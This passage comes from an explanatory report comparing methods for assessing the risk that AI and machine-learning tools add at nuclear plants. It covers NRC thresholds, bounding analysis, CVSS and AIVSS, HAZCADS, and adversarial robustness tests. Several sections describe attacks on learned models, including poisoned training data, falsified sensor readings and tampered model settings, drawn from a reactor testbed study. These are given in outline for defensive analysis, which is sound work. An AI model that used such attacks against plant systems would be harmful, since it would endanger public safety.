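so a 10% chance of a hidden link is enough to reach the middle band. Nearly three-quarters of that mean comes from the case the analysts consider unlikely.

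The guide separates uncertainty about a model's numbers from uncertainty about its structure and about what it leaves out. The NRC concedes that the size of an omission is difficult, if not impossible, to determine. A link between turbine software and backup pumps would probably be left out at first, and analysts could start to debate its probability only after someone thought of it.

A low CDF is not sufficient for approval either. The NRC also expects a change to preserve defense in depth and checks, among other things, whether it introduces a new "coupling factor" (something that could make several components fail together) without a defense against it. A single learned model that sets maintenance schedules for both the turbine and the backup pumps looks like a clear example, even if the calculated CDF barely changes. Where a risk assessment has no element that corresponds to a change,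 the NRC tells plants to modify the assessment or judge the change qualitatively, and for AI that advises maintenance staff they will often have to do the latter.

### A proposed limit for changes without NRC approval

Similar arithmetic may soon help decide whether the NRC reviews a change at all. On July 1, the NRC (2026) proposed rule changes that would let plants use risk calculations under 10 CFR 50.59, which defines the changes that need no prior approval. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the limits. The change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the CDF and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year to the LERF, and the plant's total CDF and LERF would have to stay below 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per year, respectively.

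The extra turbine trips would pass this test, but the version with weaker cooling would not. If the mean is calculated as before, a 3% chance of a link to backup cooling would be enough to fail it.

The committee supported the proposal but noted that plants would have little guidance for judging whether a change keeps enough defense in depth and safety margin. It recommended that early audits focus on these judgments, which NRC staff currently check when they review license amendments. That focus seems right for AI in particular, because new dependencies between systems are what a CDF calculation is most likely to miss, and the judgment about defense in depth is supposed to catch them.

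The proposal would also let a plant change some of the computer models used in its safety evaluations without NRC approval, provided the NRC had approved the plant's program for checking such models. The committee suggested stating explicitly that this covers digital twins. A fast learned model could then help calculate the consequences of failure, including the failure of other AI.

The change to 10 CFR 50.59 was still a proposal in late October. At that time, gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the same executive order.

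### When consequence settles the ranking

The turbine example assumes a number for every quantity. The vulnerability of a real AI component may be uncertain by several orders of magnitude, but a plant can sometimes still rank its systems.

Suppose vulnerability could be anything from 0.001 to 1. A system whose failure would do 1,000 units of harm then has a risk between 1 and 1,000 per attempted attack, while one whose failure would do 1 unit has a risk of at most 1. The first system ranks at least as high whatever the true vulnerabilities are, so measuring them would not change the order.

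The ranking is certain only if the consequences differ by at least as much as the vulnerabilities could. The next table shows how often the ranking would be wrong when the consequences differ by less, assuming the two vulnerabilities are independent and each is equally likely to fall in any of the three orders of magnitude.

| Ratio of the two consequences | Chance that the lower-consequence system has the higher risk |
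|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0% |

Consequence is a very good guide for comparing a document assistant with a reactor controller, but only a fair one for comparing two maintenance tools whose worst failures differ in consequence by a factor of 10.

The method also requires analysts to know the consequences much better than the vulnerabilities. In the turbine example, one overlooked link made each trip ten times as dangerous. Threat is also uncertain, and if it too could vary by a factor of 1,000, the consequences would have to differ by a factor of a million before the ranking was certain. But an attacker who wants to do serious harm will probably prefer the high-consequence system, which makes the ranking more likely to be right.

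### Assuming that the AI fails

A bounding analysis takes this reasoning further by assuming the AI will certainly fail in the worst way at the worst time. If the result is tolerable, nobody needs to know how likely the failure is. The NRC accepts a simple bounding analysis when the result is far below its thresholds.

For example, suppose a learned model can trip the turbine but affect nothing else, and staff must disconnect it permanently after one unexplained trip. The model can then cause at most one extra trip, which at the earlier probability adds 10⁻⁶ to the chance of core damage. This bound holds only if staff follow the disconnection rule and the model has no other connections, so an engineer would have to check both.

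The method would rule out software that decides when to service auxiliary feedwater pumps, even though the software might find worn pumps that people miss. At the plant used earlier to illustrate risk achievement worth (RAW), assuming that auxiliary feedwater always fails raised the core damage frequency (CDF) to about 1 in 100 per year, which no regulator would accept.

This is the main objection to bounding: it blocks useful systems. An AI that always fails never does any good, so the assumption removes every benefit from the calculation. Adelard counts earlier detection of faults among the potential benefits of AI and warns that additional spurious trips could cancel it out. Whether they would depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose a working model prevents 0.2 trips a year and a failed one causes 0.3. If the model has failed with probability p, the expected change in trips per year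 is

0.3p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.2

which is a reduction for any p below 0.4. Bounding sets p to 1 and rejects a model that would help even if it had a one-in-three chance of being broken. A very rough estimate of p would be enough to get this decision right. The NRC is also relatively relaxed about changes that reduce risk overall, and generally expects a plant to be able to argue for them without a detailed calculation.

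An engineer can often make the worst case acceptable by restricting what the AI can do. But Adelard notes that these restrictions also reduce the benefit of using AI.

Bounding also hides differences between designs. In the University of Illinois heat-exchanger study, one learned model was about seven times as easy to mislead as another with nearly the same accuracy. If the analyst assumes that both fail, the analysis treats them as equal, and a developer has no reason to choose the more robust one.

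Putting a bounding assumption into an otherwise realistic probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) can also make an important component look unimportant. If the assessment already assumes that an AI has disabled auxiliary feedwater, marking one of the feedwater pumps as failed doesn't change the calculated risk, so the pump's risk achievement worth (RAW) is exactly 1. The NRC warns that mixing cautious and realistic estimates can bias importance measures in particular.

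It still makes sense to start with a bounding analysis, though these objections are good reasons not to stop there. Risk analysts typically screen fires, floods and earthquakes in stages, and reserve the detailed work for the larger contributors. If an AI component passes the screening even when it is assumed to fail, the plant need not pay to estimate its vulnerability. An estimate, or an extra layer of protection, would be worth paying for on the components that do not pass.

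### Risk matrices

Many organizations use a matrix instead of calculating risk, with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of consequence along the other. Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticized this practice in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), partly because a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose a risk matrix defines "medium" likelihood as 0.001 to 0.1, "high" likelihood as anything above that, and "moderate" consequence as 10 to 1,000 units of harm. A system that fails with probability 0.09 and does 900 units of harm has a risk of 81 and falls in the medium-moderate cell. A second system that fails with probability 0.11 and does 11 units of harm has a risk of about 1.2 but falls in the high-moderate cell. The matrix ranks the second system higher, although the first has about 67 times the risk. Even within the medium-moderate cell,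 risk can range from 0.01 to 100.

Reversals like this are most common when severe failures tend to be rarer than mild ones. Nuclear plants have this pattern because their designers worked hard to make severe accidents rare. The regulators' four-region chart avoids this particular error because it has no axis for likelihood.

The US Department of Homeland Security required grant proposals to include matrices that plot threat against consequence. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) could see no connection between these matrices and sound risk management.

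### Adversaries who adapt

Cox (2008) also objected to the attack formula itself, arguing in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on it can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk the most.

One reason is that the formula omits correlations between its factors. Suppose an attack on a monitoring tool causes a reactor trip. On most days the conditional core damage probability is 10⁻⁶, but on the 10% of days when a backup pump is out of service for repair, it is 10⁻⁴. The average, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, is right for an attacker who picks a day at random, but for one who waits for the repair, the probability is 10⁻⁴, about nine times as high. The threat, the vulnerability and the average consequence are the same in both cases.

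Brown and Cox's main objection is that attackers respond to what they learn, including about the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the list might avoid the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and attempt whatever they rate most likely to succeed. The ranking would then prove correct even if the experts had chosen the order at random.

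Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In a hypothetical example from Brown and Cox, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both. Under a conventional analysis, an attacker who only wants to succeed would choose plan B, so the defender should spend everything on defense against B. The table gives the expected deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's assumptions, if the attacker can find out beforehand whether a plan would work.

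| Defense | Attacker investigates neither plan | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best only if the attacker investigates neither plan. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out could choose the split, since its worst result is 144,000 deaths rather than 342,000. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimization, which minimizes the worst expected loss across all cases the defender cannot rule out.

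They also write that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans, because the attacker will then sometimes give up. This is inconsistent with their own numbers. The chance of an attempt falls from 100% to 72%, but every attempt now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%.

This example is especially relevant to learned models, because an attacker who obtains a copy of one can experiment on it in private. In the Illinois study, deliberately chosen changes often misled models that random changes almost never misled. A learned model has no single correct vulnerability figure, because the figure depends on how much the attacker knows and how hard the attacker searches.

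Past success rates can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox give invented records for two types of attack, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. It looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only that row would conclude that A is about four times as likely to succeed and spend the budget on stopping it. If the new defenses push attackers toward B, their success rate will roughly double. A plant could make the same mistake with security tests of two AI systems if experts did most of the testing on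 one and beginners did most of it on the other.

### Replies to the criticism

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in 2010, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". In *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell defends using PRA to assess terrorism risk, but acknowledges its limits and proposes examining and testing other approaches alongside it.

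In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer several of Ezell's objections. Ezell wrote that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. Ezell also complained that toy examples do not prove the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answer that a toy example is enough to disprove a general claim.

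The argument over expert judgment is partly empirical. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts predict political conflicts slightly worse than random guessing. Ezell points to a US military program for forecasting crises that had a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox respond with an evaluation of the program, which found that simple models could nearly meet that standard using the recent past and a few fixed facts such as population. A model that relies only on the recent past will miss every new conflict, so a high score is little evidence that it can warn of one.

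Brown and Cox are right about the logic, and their point about missing knowledge is hard to answer. Still, "a useful first-order indicator" is a modest claim, and invented examples cannot show how often the indicator misleads people in practice. Robust optimization also needs more information than they suggest when they write that "better risk analysis is easy", because the defender has to know which cases to include, and the method cannot guard against the worst case if it is left out.

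One of their criticisms has much less force at a nuclear plant. They object that PRA, as Homeland Security used it, considered targets one by one and ignored how a power grid or pipeline network functions as a whole. A reactor's PRA models how its equipment works together, so it can estimate what follows from a successful attack, provided the analyst accounts for the attack's timing. The threat term is the weak part of the formula at a plant.

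SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes a passage describing Cox's proposed alternative, a two-level model. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses a defense accordingly. Suppose successful attacks on two systems would do 10 and 6 units of harm, and the defender's budget could halve the harm at either one. If the defender spends everything on the first system, the attacker switches to the second and does 6 units of harm. If harm falls in proportion to spending, the defender does best by putting seven-eighths of the budget into the first system and the rest into the second, which limits the loss to about 5.6 at either. The method works only if the defender knows what the attacker wants.

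Analysts could also leave threat out and assume that a capable attacker tries. Multiplying vulnerability by consequence then gives the expected harm per attempt. Analysts cannot add that figure to a core damage frequency, which is measured per year, but they can use it to compare systems without guessing anyone's intentions.

### Hazard analysis in four phases

Analysts can also look for ways to reduce risk without calculating it. Adelard proposes a hazard analysis for systems that contain AI, with four phases and no requirement for failure probabilities. For the turbine software it might go as follows:

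1. **Scoping.** The analysts decide where the system ends. If they draw the boundary around the software, they leave out the planners who act on its advice. If they draw it around the turbine, they leave out the reactor's safety systems.
2. **Modeling.** They describe the system from several viewpoints, such as its architecture, the tasks people perform, its supply chain, and who controls what.
3. **Hazard identification.** They challenge each description with guidewords, which are standard prompts such as "more", "less" and "other". "Less" maintenance could mean more trips, and "other" data could mean records from the wrong pump. A prompt about trust might lead them to ask whether planners will still question the software after a year of good advice.
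4. **Acceptance and monitoring.** They consider the risks, check whether they have covered enough kinds of AI failure, and decide what should trigger a new analysis.

The modeling phase is probably the most valuable for AI. A diagram of who relies on the software's output could show that the turbine and pump schedules both depend on one model, which therefore affects backup cooling. A diagram of the software alone would not show this. In the numerical example, someone had to notice that link before anything could be calculated.

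The method is incomplete. There is no established set of guidewords for AI yet, and Adelard lists developing one as a research topic. It also says that analysts should use some metric or criterion to judge whether they have covered enough kinds of failure, but it does not provide one. Two competent teams could find the same hazards in the same software and still disagree about whether to install it.

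### Strategies that need no probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier start from the problem that PRA requires a list of everything that could go wrong. For a reactor, decades of work have produced a fairly good list. For software built on a language model, they consider PRA impractical, particularly against adversaries who adapt. They turn instead to a catalog of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine, military science and other fields, in five overlapping groups:

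| Group | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Make the system withstand surprises | Safety margins, physical separation, fail-safe design |
| Reactive | Detect trouble and respond | Early warning, automatic containment |
| Formal | Find risks systematically | Fault trees, checklists, hazard studies |
| Counter-adversarial | Frustrate someone who adapts | Deception, random changes of routine |
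| Multi-stage | Keep options open over time | Prototypes, research, hedging |

Several methods in Gutfraind and Bier's catalog come from nuclear engineering and similar fields and are rare in AI. They include bounding analysis and the checkride, in which an experienced operator evaluates a new one before the newcomer works alone. But the catalog is uneven. It also includes "bluff" and "unicorn hunting" (seeking bets with rare but enormous payoffs), which have no obvious use in a control room, and it lists probabilistic risk management despite the paper's theme.

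Gutfraind and Bier narrow the catalog to a few dozen strategies by considering the system's impact, the resources available and whether adversaries are a concern. A low-impact reporting tool for trained staff may need only ordinary good design, such as access control and safe defaults, while a complex system justifies training, monitoring and an incident team. Consequence thus determines how much effort to make, even when nobody calculates a risk.

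They have also asked a language model to match strategies to the parts of a project. The suggestions were usually infeasible or too complex, but some were interesting, and an engineer had to choose among them.

The evidence that the catalog helps is thin. Gutfraind and Bier cite one earlier study, which applied it to reducing hallucinations in a language model that looked up answers in a knowledge base, much as plant document assistants do. The reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and found that the project team had already considered or used another 31%. These figures suggest that the catalog is a good source of ideas, but they do not show that hallucinations became less common, and the study did not look at attacks.

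Gutfraind and Bier also warn that overlapping safety systems add cost and complexity and can create new ways to fail, citing the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They suggest refining the combination over several prototypes and moving toward probabilistic methods as data accumulate, which may help identify cheaper ways to reduce risk. Without probabilities, plant managers may know that a second sensor and a better-trained operator would both help, but not which to pay for.

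## What methods measure the security risk that AI adds?

No established method gives a single figure for the security risk that a learned model adds to a nuclear plant. Some methods grade the consequence of a successful attack, some score how easy an attack would be, and a few combine the two. Almost all of them assume the threat, meaning the chance that someone attempts an attack, rather than estimate it. Research has concentrated on AI as a defense. For example, *A Systematic Literature Review on AI-Based Cybersecurity in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) reviews 23 papers and focuses on how AI can help assess and counter attacks rather than on the new weaknesses AI brings.

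### International security levels

Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance on computer security, revised in 2021, analysts begin by listing the functions that keep a plant safe and secure. They work out the worst consequence if an attacker compromised each function, then assign that function a level from 1 (the strictest protection) to 5. Engineers group systems of the same level into zones and control the traffic between zones, so that an office computer at level 5 cannot send commands to a protection system at level 1. In the agency's illustrative scheme, process control systems are at level 2, real-time displays at level 3, and maintenance records and work permits at level 4.

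A companion guide ranks the effects an attack can have on a function. From mildest to worst, the function carries on as normal, fails, misbehaves in a way that operators can see, or changes without anyone noticing. Changing a conventional controller unnoticed takes a skilled attacker. Doing the same to a learned model may take much less skill, because a wrong estimate of a pump's condition looks just like a right one. A plant that applied the ranking consistently might therefore give some AI tools a stricter security level than ordinary software that does the same job.

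The method leaves out how easily an attack would succeed, so two models with the same job get the same level even if one is far easier to mislead.

### US cybersecurity rules

Operating US reactors follow 10 CFR 73.54, a rule from 2009. Each plant must identify all digital equipment that performs or supports a safety, security or emergency function, and protect these "critical digital assets" with a long list of security controls or justified alternatives. The classification is close to yes or no, although industry guidance lets plants apply fewer controls where a compromise would have only indirect effects. NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), a draft guide from June, reports that in 2010 the commissioners extended the rule to equipment elsewhere in the plant, such as in the turbine hall, that has a "nexus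 to radiological health and safety".

A newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, starts from the consequences of an attack. It is part of the new licensing framework for reactors, Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* lists two results that a cyberattack must not cause. One is a release that exceeds the off-site dose limits for accidents, which are 25 rem (250 millisieverts) at the site boundary over the worst two hours. The other is the loss of digital equipment that the plant needs for physical security. Both rules fix the threat in advance by requiring a plant to withstand attackers up to the "design-basis threat", an official description whose details are largely secret.

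The draft guide sets out an analysis in three tiers, which stops as soon as the plant has shown that an attack cannot cause either result:

1. At the facility level, analysts assume that an attack succeeds the moment the attacker gains access. If the reactor's design and physical protection still prevent both results, the work ends there.
2. At the function level, they study how an attacker could reach the functions that matter, and try to remove the access altogether, for instance with a ban on wireless devices or a one-way data link.
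3. At the system level, they work out the remaining attacks in detail and choose controls to prevent, detect and respond to them.

The first tier suits AI well because it is a bounding analysis, which doesn't require anyone to estimate how easily an attacker could mislead the model. NRC also gives an example that fits maintenance software, in which an attacker tampers with a digital calibration tool through its supplier and the tool then miscalibrates an analog instrument. A bad AI tool can therefore harm a plant with analog controls even if it never connects to them.

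However, the dose threshold, read literally, is so high that an attack could melt the core without reaching it, provided the containment held. At Three Mile Island, about half the core melted, and people nearby received an average of roughly 1 millirem. The draft also gives little guidance on partial failure. Its instructions for assessing a compromised function list only two outcomes, that the function fails or that it performs as expected, although elsewhere the draft has analysts assume that an attack can change how a function behaves. A manipulated model keeps running and gives wrong answers, which fits neither outcome. The international ranking handles this case better.

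As of mid-July, only plants licensed under Part 53 could choose the newer rule. The draft guide would extend that choice to reactors with older types of license, including the existing fleet. The guide accompanies NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a package of rule changes proposed on June 26 to reduce regulatory burden, with comments due by July 27. An AI monitoring tool in the turbine hall that counts as a critical digital asset under the old rule could be excluded at the first tier under the new one.

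### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory's Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) also takes the attacker's success for granted. A team of managers and engineers lists the events that would hurt the organization most. It gives each a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria: the area affected, the duration, public safety, the cost of recovery, the breadth of the attack, and how far staff could still trust the system afterwards. The severity is a weighted sum:

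severity = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₆s₆

For each of the few worst events, the team maps the equipment, people and suppliers involved, and then works out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, the team looks for engineering changes that would make the event impossible or much milder. A typical example is a mechanical relief valve, which limits the pressure whatever the software commands.

The choice of weights can change which events rank as most severe. If all the weights are equal, a long and costly outage that scores 5 for duration, 5 for cost and 1 for everything else has a severity of 14. An event that scores 5 for public safety and 1 for everything else has a severity of 10. A nuclear plant would presumably weight public safety heavily, but the team using the method chooses the weights.

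A team can apply CCE to a learned model without knowing anything about the model, because a relief valve protects against a hallucinated command as well as a malicious one. But the analysis takes so much expert time that a team can do it for only a handful of events, and an AI tool that plays no part in those events gets no review.

### Severity scores

Security teams in every industry use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains. An analyst rates a single software flaw on whether an attacker can exploit it over a network or only at the machine, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or help from a user, and how badly it would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed numerical value, and a formula turns these values into a score from 0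 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 and above are "critical". The current version, 4.0, uses a lookup table instead of the formula, but version 3.1 is still widely used and is easier to follow by hand.

The forum that maintains CVSS cautions that the score measures severity, not risk. The base score doesn't account for the plant, although an analyst can adjust it for local conditions. CVSS also scores particular flaws, preferably ones that a patch can remove. A learned model's sensitivity to altered inputs is a matter of degree and no patch can remove it, so it's unclear what an analyst should score.

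OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of web security flaws, has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill this gap. Version 0.5, from 2025, was a draft for AI agents. The analyst rates ten features of the agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools, its memory and how opaque its decisions are, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The sum is the agent score, and

AIVSS = (CVSS score + agent score) / 2 × threat multiplier

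where the multiplier is at most 1 and depends on whether anyone is known to have exploited the flaw. The ten features are sensible things to worry about, but the average has an odd effect. A simple model with few agent features scores lower than ordinary software with exactly the same flaw.

### Robustness tests

A robustness test, such as the one in the University of Illinois heat-exchanger study, measures how vulnerable the model itself is to changes in its inputs. The tester needs the trained model, a set of test cases, a limit on how far the inputs may change, and a definition of a harmful error. The result is the percentage of cases in which a search finds a change within that limit that causes such an error.

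That percentage is a lower bound, since a better search can only find more failures. Some researchers instead prove an upper bound. Suppose an anomaly detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 10, and a mathematical analysis of the network proves that the score changes by at most 4 points per degree of change in a temperature reading. An attacker who can shift the reading by up to half a degree can lower the score by at most 2 points, so any fault that would have scored above 12 still triggers the alarm, whichever shift within that limit the attacker chooses. For large neural networks, the provable limit on sensitivity is usually much higher than the actual sensitivity, so a model may be much safer than researchers can prove.

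These tests come closest to measuring the vulnerability term in the attack formula, but they don't cover how the attacker reaches the data or what a wrong output would do to the plant.

### Catalogs of attacks

Two well-known references complement these methods by classifying attacks on AI, though neither measures risk. ATLAS, a database from the US nonprofit MITRE, organizes known attack techniques by the attacker's goal and includes case studies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

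Both are good checklists. An engineer who has tested a model only against altered inputs can use either one to see that the tests don't cover poisoned training data. But neither includes probabilities or consequences for the plant, and counting how many of the listed techniques a plant has blocked is misleading, because a plant that has blocked 90 of 100 may have left the easiest one open.

### Joining hazard analysis to fault trees

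The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, developed HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems) with Sandia National Laboratories. It combines fault trees with systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

1. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the people.
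2. They consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. It could be missing, it could happen when it should not, it could come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it could stop too soon or go on too long.
3. They add the unsafe actions to the plant's fault trees, beside the failed pumps and valves.
4. They recalculate the plant's risk with the unsafe action assumed to happen. The size of the increase determines how much protection the system needs.

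Companion methods then look for the causes of each unsafe action, whether faults or attacks, and help engineers pick protections.

HAZCADS is especially useful for AI because its analysis begins with an action. An analyst can enter "nobody services the worn pump" in a fault tree without knowing how a neural network might cause it. This fills the gap that advisory software leaves in ordinary risk assessments. The method produces a graded risk-reduction target tied to core damage frequency. It does not estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds. The whole calculation also depends on the diagram. If the analysts leave the maintenance planner out of it, the unsafe action will not appear in the fault tree.

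### The Georgia Tech and Idaho testbed

*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems*, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Idaho National Laboratory, describes a project that attacked machine-learning software for reactors and rated the results. The researchers used a testbed that imitates a reactor's digital controls. Two plant-level models predicted malfunctions and determined control actions, and two component-level models classified the condition of equipment and forecast its readings. The researchers built the system twice, once with a conventional machine-learning framework and once with AutoML, software that selects and tunes models automatically. They then attacked the training data, the live readings and the models.

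*Cyber Risk Assessment of Traditional and Automated Machine Learning* (Yockey, 2023), a set of slides, describes in more detail what seems to be an earlier stage of the same work. The testbed joined a simulated pressurized water reactor to a real industrial controller. The training data came from a single 420-minute change of power, with 70 variables recorded every 50 milliseconds. This produced about 504,000 snapshots, but most were nearly identical to their neighbors, so the data had little variety for its size. In one test, tampering with a model's settings raised the share of its training data that it classified as abnormal from 1.7% to half.

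Yockey rated the likelihood and impact of each attack as low, medium or high. Likelihood depended on how complex the attack was and how much inside knowledge it required. Impact depended on how much the model's accuracy changed. The likelihood ratings were the same for the conventional and AutoML versions of the model, but false live readings had a greater impact on the conventional version, and tampering with stored data had a greater impact on the AutoML version.

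The published assessment concludes that the conventional and AutoML versions were similarly resilient. This is fair evidence that choosing AutoML is not a major security decision in itself, but testing one system of each kind on one testbed can't prove "that neither is inherently more secure", as the assessment claims. Ignoring which attack is in which cell, the two risk matrices in the slides differ in only one place, where a likely attack has medium impact on the conventional version and low impact on the AutoML version.

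The more serious limitation is that "impact" measures only a loss of accuracy, with no estimate of its effect on the reactor. "Likelihood" measures the difficulty of an attack, which is closer to vulnerability than to the chance that anyone tries. The slides also assume that the reactor has no connection to outside networks, so an attacker has to be on site. Dragos, an industrial security company, argues in a white paper on the British nuclear regulator's website that plants will find this isolation harder to keep as they replace old equipment. A remotely controlled plant would already lack it. Yockey recommends several protections but leaves testing them for future work.

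### Scoring one pump detector

A single invented case makes the differences between the methods easier to see. Suppose a US plant installs a machine-learning anomaly detector on its main feedwater pump. The detector receives vibration and temperature readings over the company's business network and shows maintenance staff whether the pump needs attention. It cannot start or stop any equipment. A reviewer discovers that it accepts readings from any computer on that network without checking their source, so an intruder could send false readings that make a worn pump look healthy.

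Under the newer US rule, the analysts assume the attack works. The pump breaks, the reactor trips and auxiliary feedwater takes over. Nobody off site receives a dose, so the analysis ends at the first tier. The older rule might well lead to a different result, because losing main feedwater causes an unplanned shutdown, and the pump's controls would normally count as critical. Whether a tool that only advises on maintenance also counts is debatable.

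In CVSS 3.1, the reviewer enters a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network (0.85), with little difficulty (0.77), no account (0.85) and no help from a user (0.85). The effect is a serious loss of integrity (0.56) and nothing else. Then

ease of exploitation = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

and the sum, rounded up to one decimal place, is 7.5, or "high". In the AIVSS draft, the detector might get 1 point for opacity and half a point for its dependence on context. With a threat multiplier of 1, its score is (7.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 4.5, which would be "medium" on the CVSS scale.

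For HAZCADS, the unsafe action is that nobody services a worn pump. Suppose that without a working detector the pump would break in service once every 10 years. In the accident sequence used earlier, operators had a 9 in 10 chance of restoring main feedwater. They cannot restore a broken pump (assuming the plant has no spare), so that defense always fails. With the other figures unchanged, the core damage frequency rises by

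0.1 × 1/10,000 × 1 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶ per year

which is right at the edge of what the NRC treats as a very small increase.

Suppose the same model also rates the auxiliary feedwater pumps, and the intruder can hide wear in those too. If auxiliary feedwater then fails once in 100 demands, the increase is 10⁻⁴ per year, which equals the NRC's benchmark for all accidents at a plant combined.

| Method | Main pump only | Same model also rates the backup pumps |
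|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 73.110, first tier | No further analysis | Further analysis probably needed |
| CVSS 3.1 | 7.5 (high) | 7.5 (high) |
| AIVSS 0.5 | 4.5 (medium) | 4.5 (medium) |
| HAZCADS | +10⁻⁶ per year | +10⁻⁴ per year |

For the main pump alone, the flaw is serious under one method and requires no action under another. Both results are correct for what each method measures, because the flaw is easy to exploit but does little radiological harm. In the other column, the risk is a hundred times greater, but the severity scores are the same.

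The methods based on consequence give the better answer here only if someone notices that one model serves both sets of pumps. If nobody does, analysts will drop the detector in the first tier of the analysis and the flaw will remain. A security team that fixed every flaw with a severity score above 7 would have closed it in either case, without knowing anything about feedwater. This is a good practical reason to use a severity score alongside a consequence analysis, especially when the repair is as simple as checking where the data came from.

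### Have incidents tested any of these methods?

There is no public record of an attack on a learned model at a nuclear plant, so nobody has been able to check any of these methods against one. Incidents with conventional software are rare too, and accounts of them need care. Setianingsih, Pulungan and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Assessment Methods for Cybersecurity in Nuclear Facilities*, list four under the heading of cyberattacks:

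- In 2003, the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a consultant's network, and staff lost a safety display for nearly five hours. The worm was spreading at random, and the reactor was already shut down.
- In 2006, heavy network traffic at Browns Ferry in Alabama disabled pump controls, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. This was a malfunction, with no known attacker.
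- In 2008, a software update on an office computer at the Hatch plant in Georgia reset data on the control network, and the reactor shut itself down. This was an accident as well.
- In 2010, the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing operators normal readings. It was certainly an attack, but on an enrichment plant and not a reactor.

The shutdowns at Browns Ferry and Hatch ended safely, which fits the assumption that a reactor's other layers of protection will contain most software failures. But the consequence methods depend on inventories of critical equipment, which could easily leave out the computer that caused the Hatch shutdown because it was on the business network. CVSS would not have helped either, because no attacker was exploiting a flaw in the software.

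The absence of a disaster proves less than one might hope. US reactors have run for roughly 2,200 reactor-years since the Davis-Besse incident without a cyberattack that damaged a core. If such attacks occurred at a constant rate, zero events in that time would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below

3 / 2,200 ≈ 1 in 700 per reactor per year

That is 14 times the NRC's benchmark for core damage from all causes. The rate also varies over time because attackers' abilities change.

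Outside the nuclear industry, researchers have tested CVSS and found it a poor guide to what attackers do. In 2014, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared scores with records of real exploits and found that fixing flaws because of a high score was no better than picking them at random. The forum behind CVSS now also offers a separate system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit within 30 days, and it checks those predictions against observed attacks. This validation relies on thousands of exploited flaws in common software, and learned models in nuclear plants have no comparable record.

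### How Britain rates the threat

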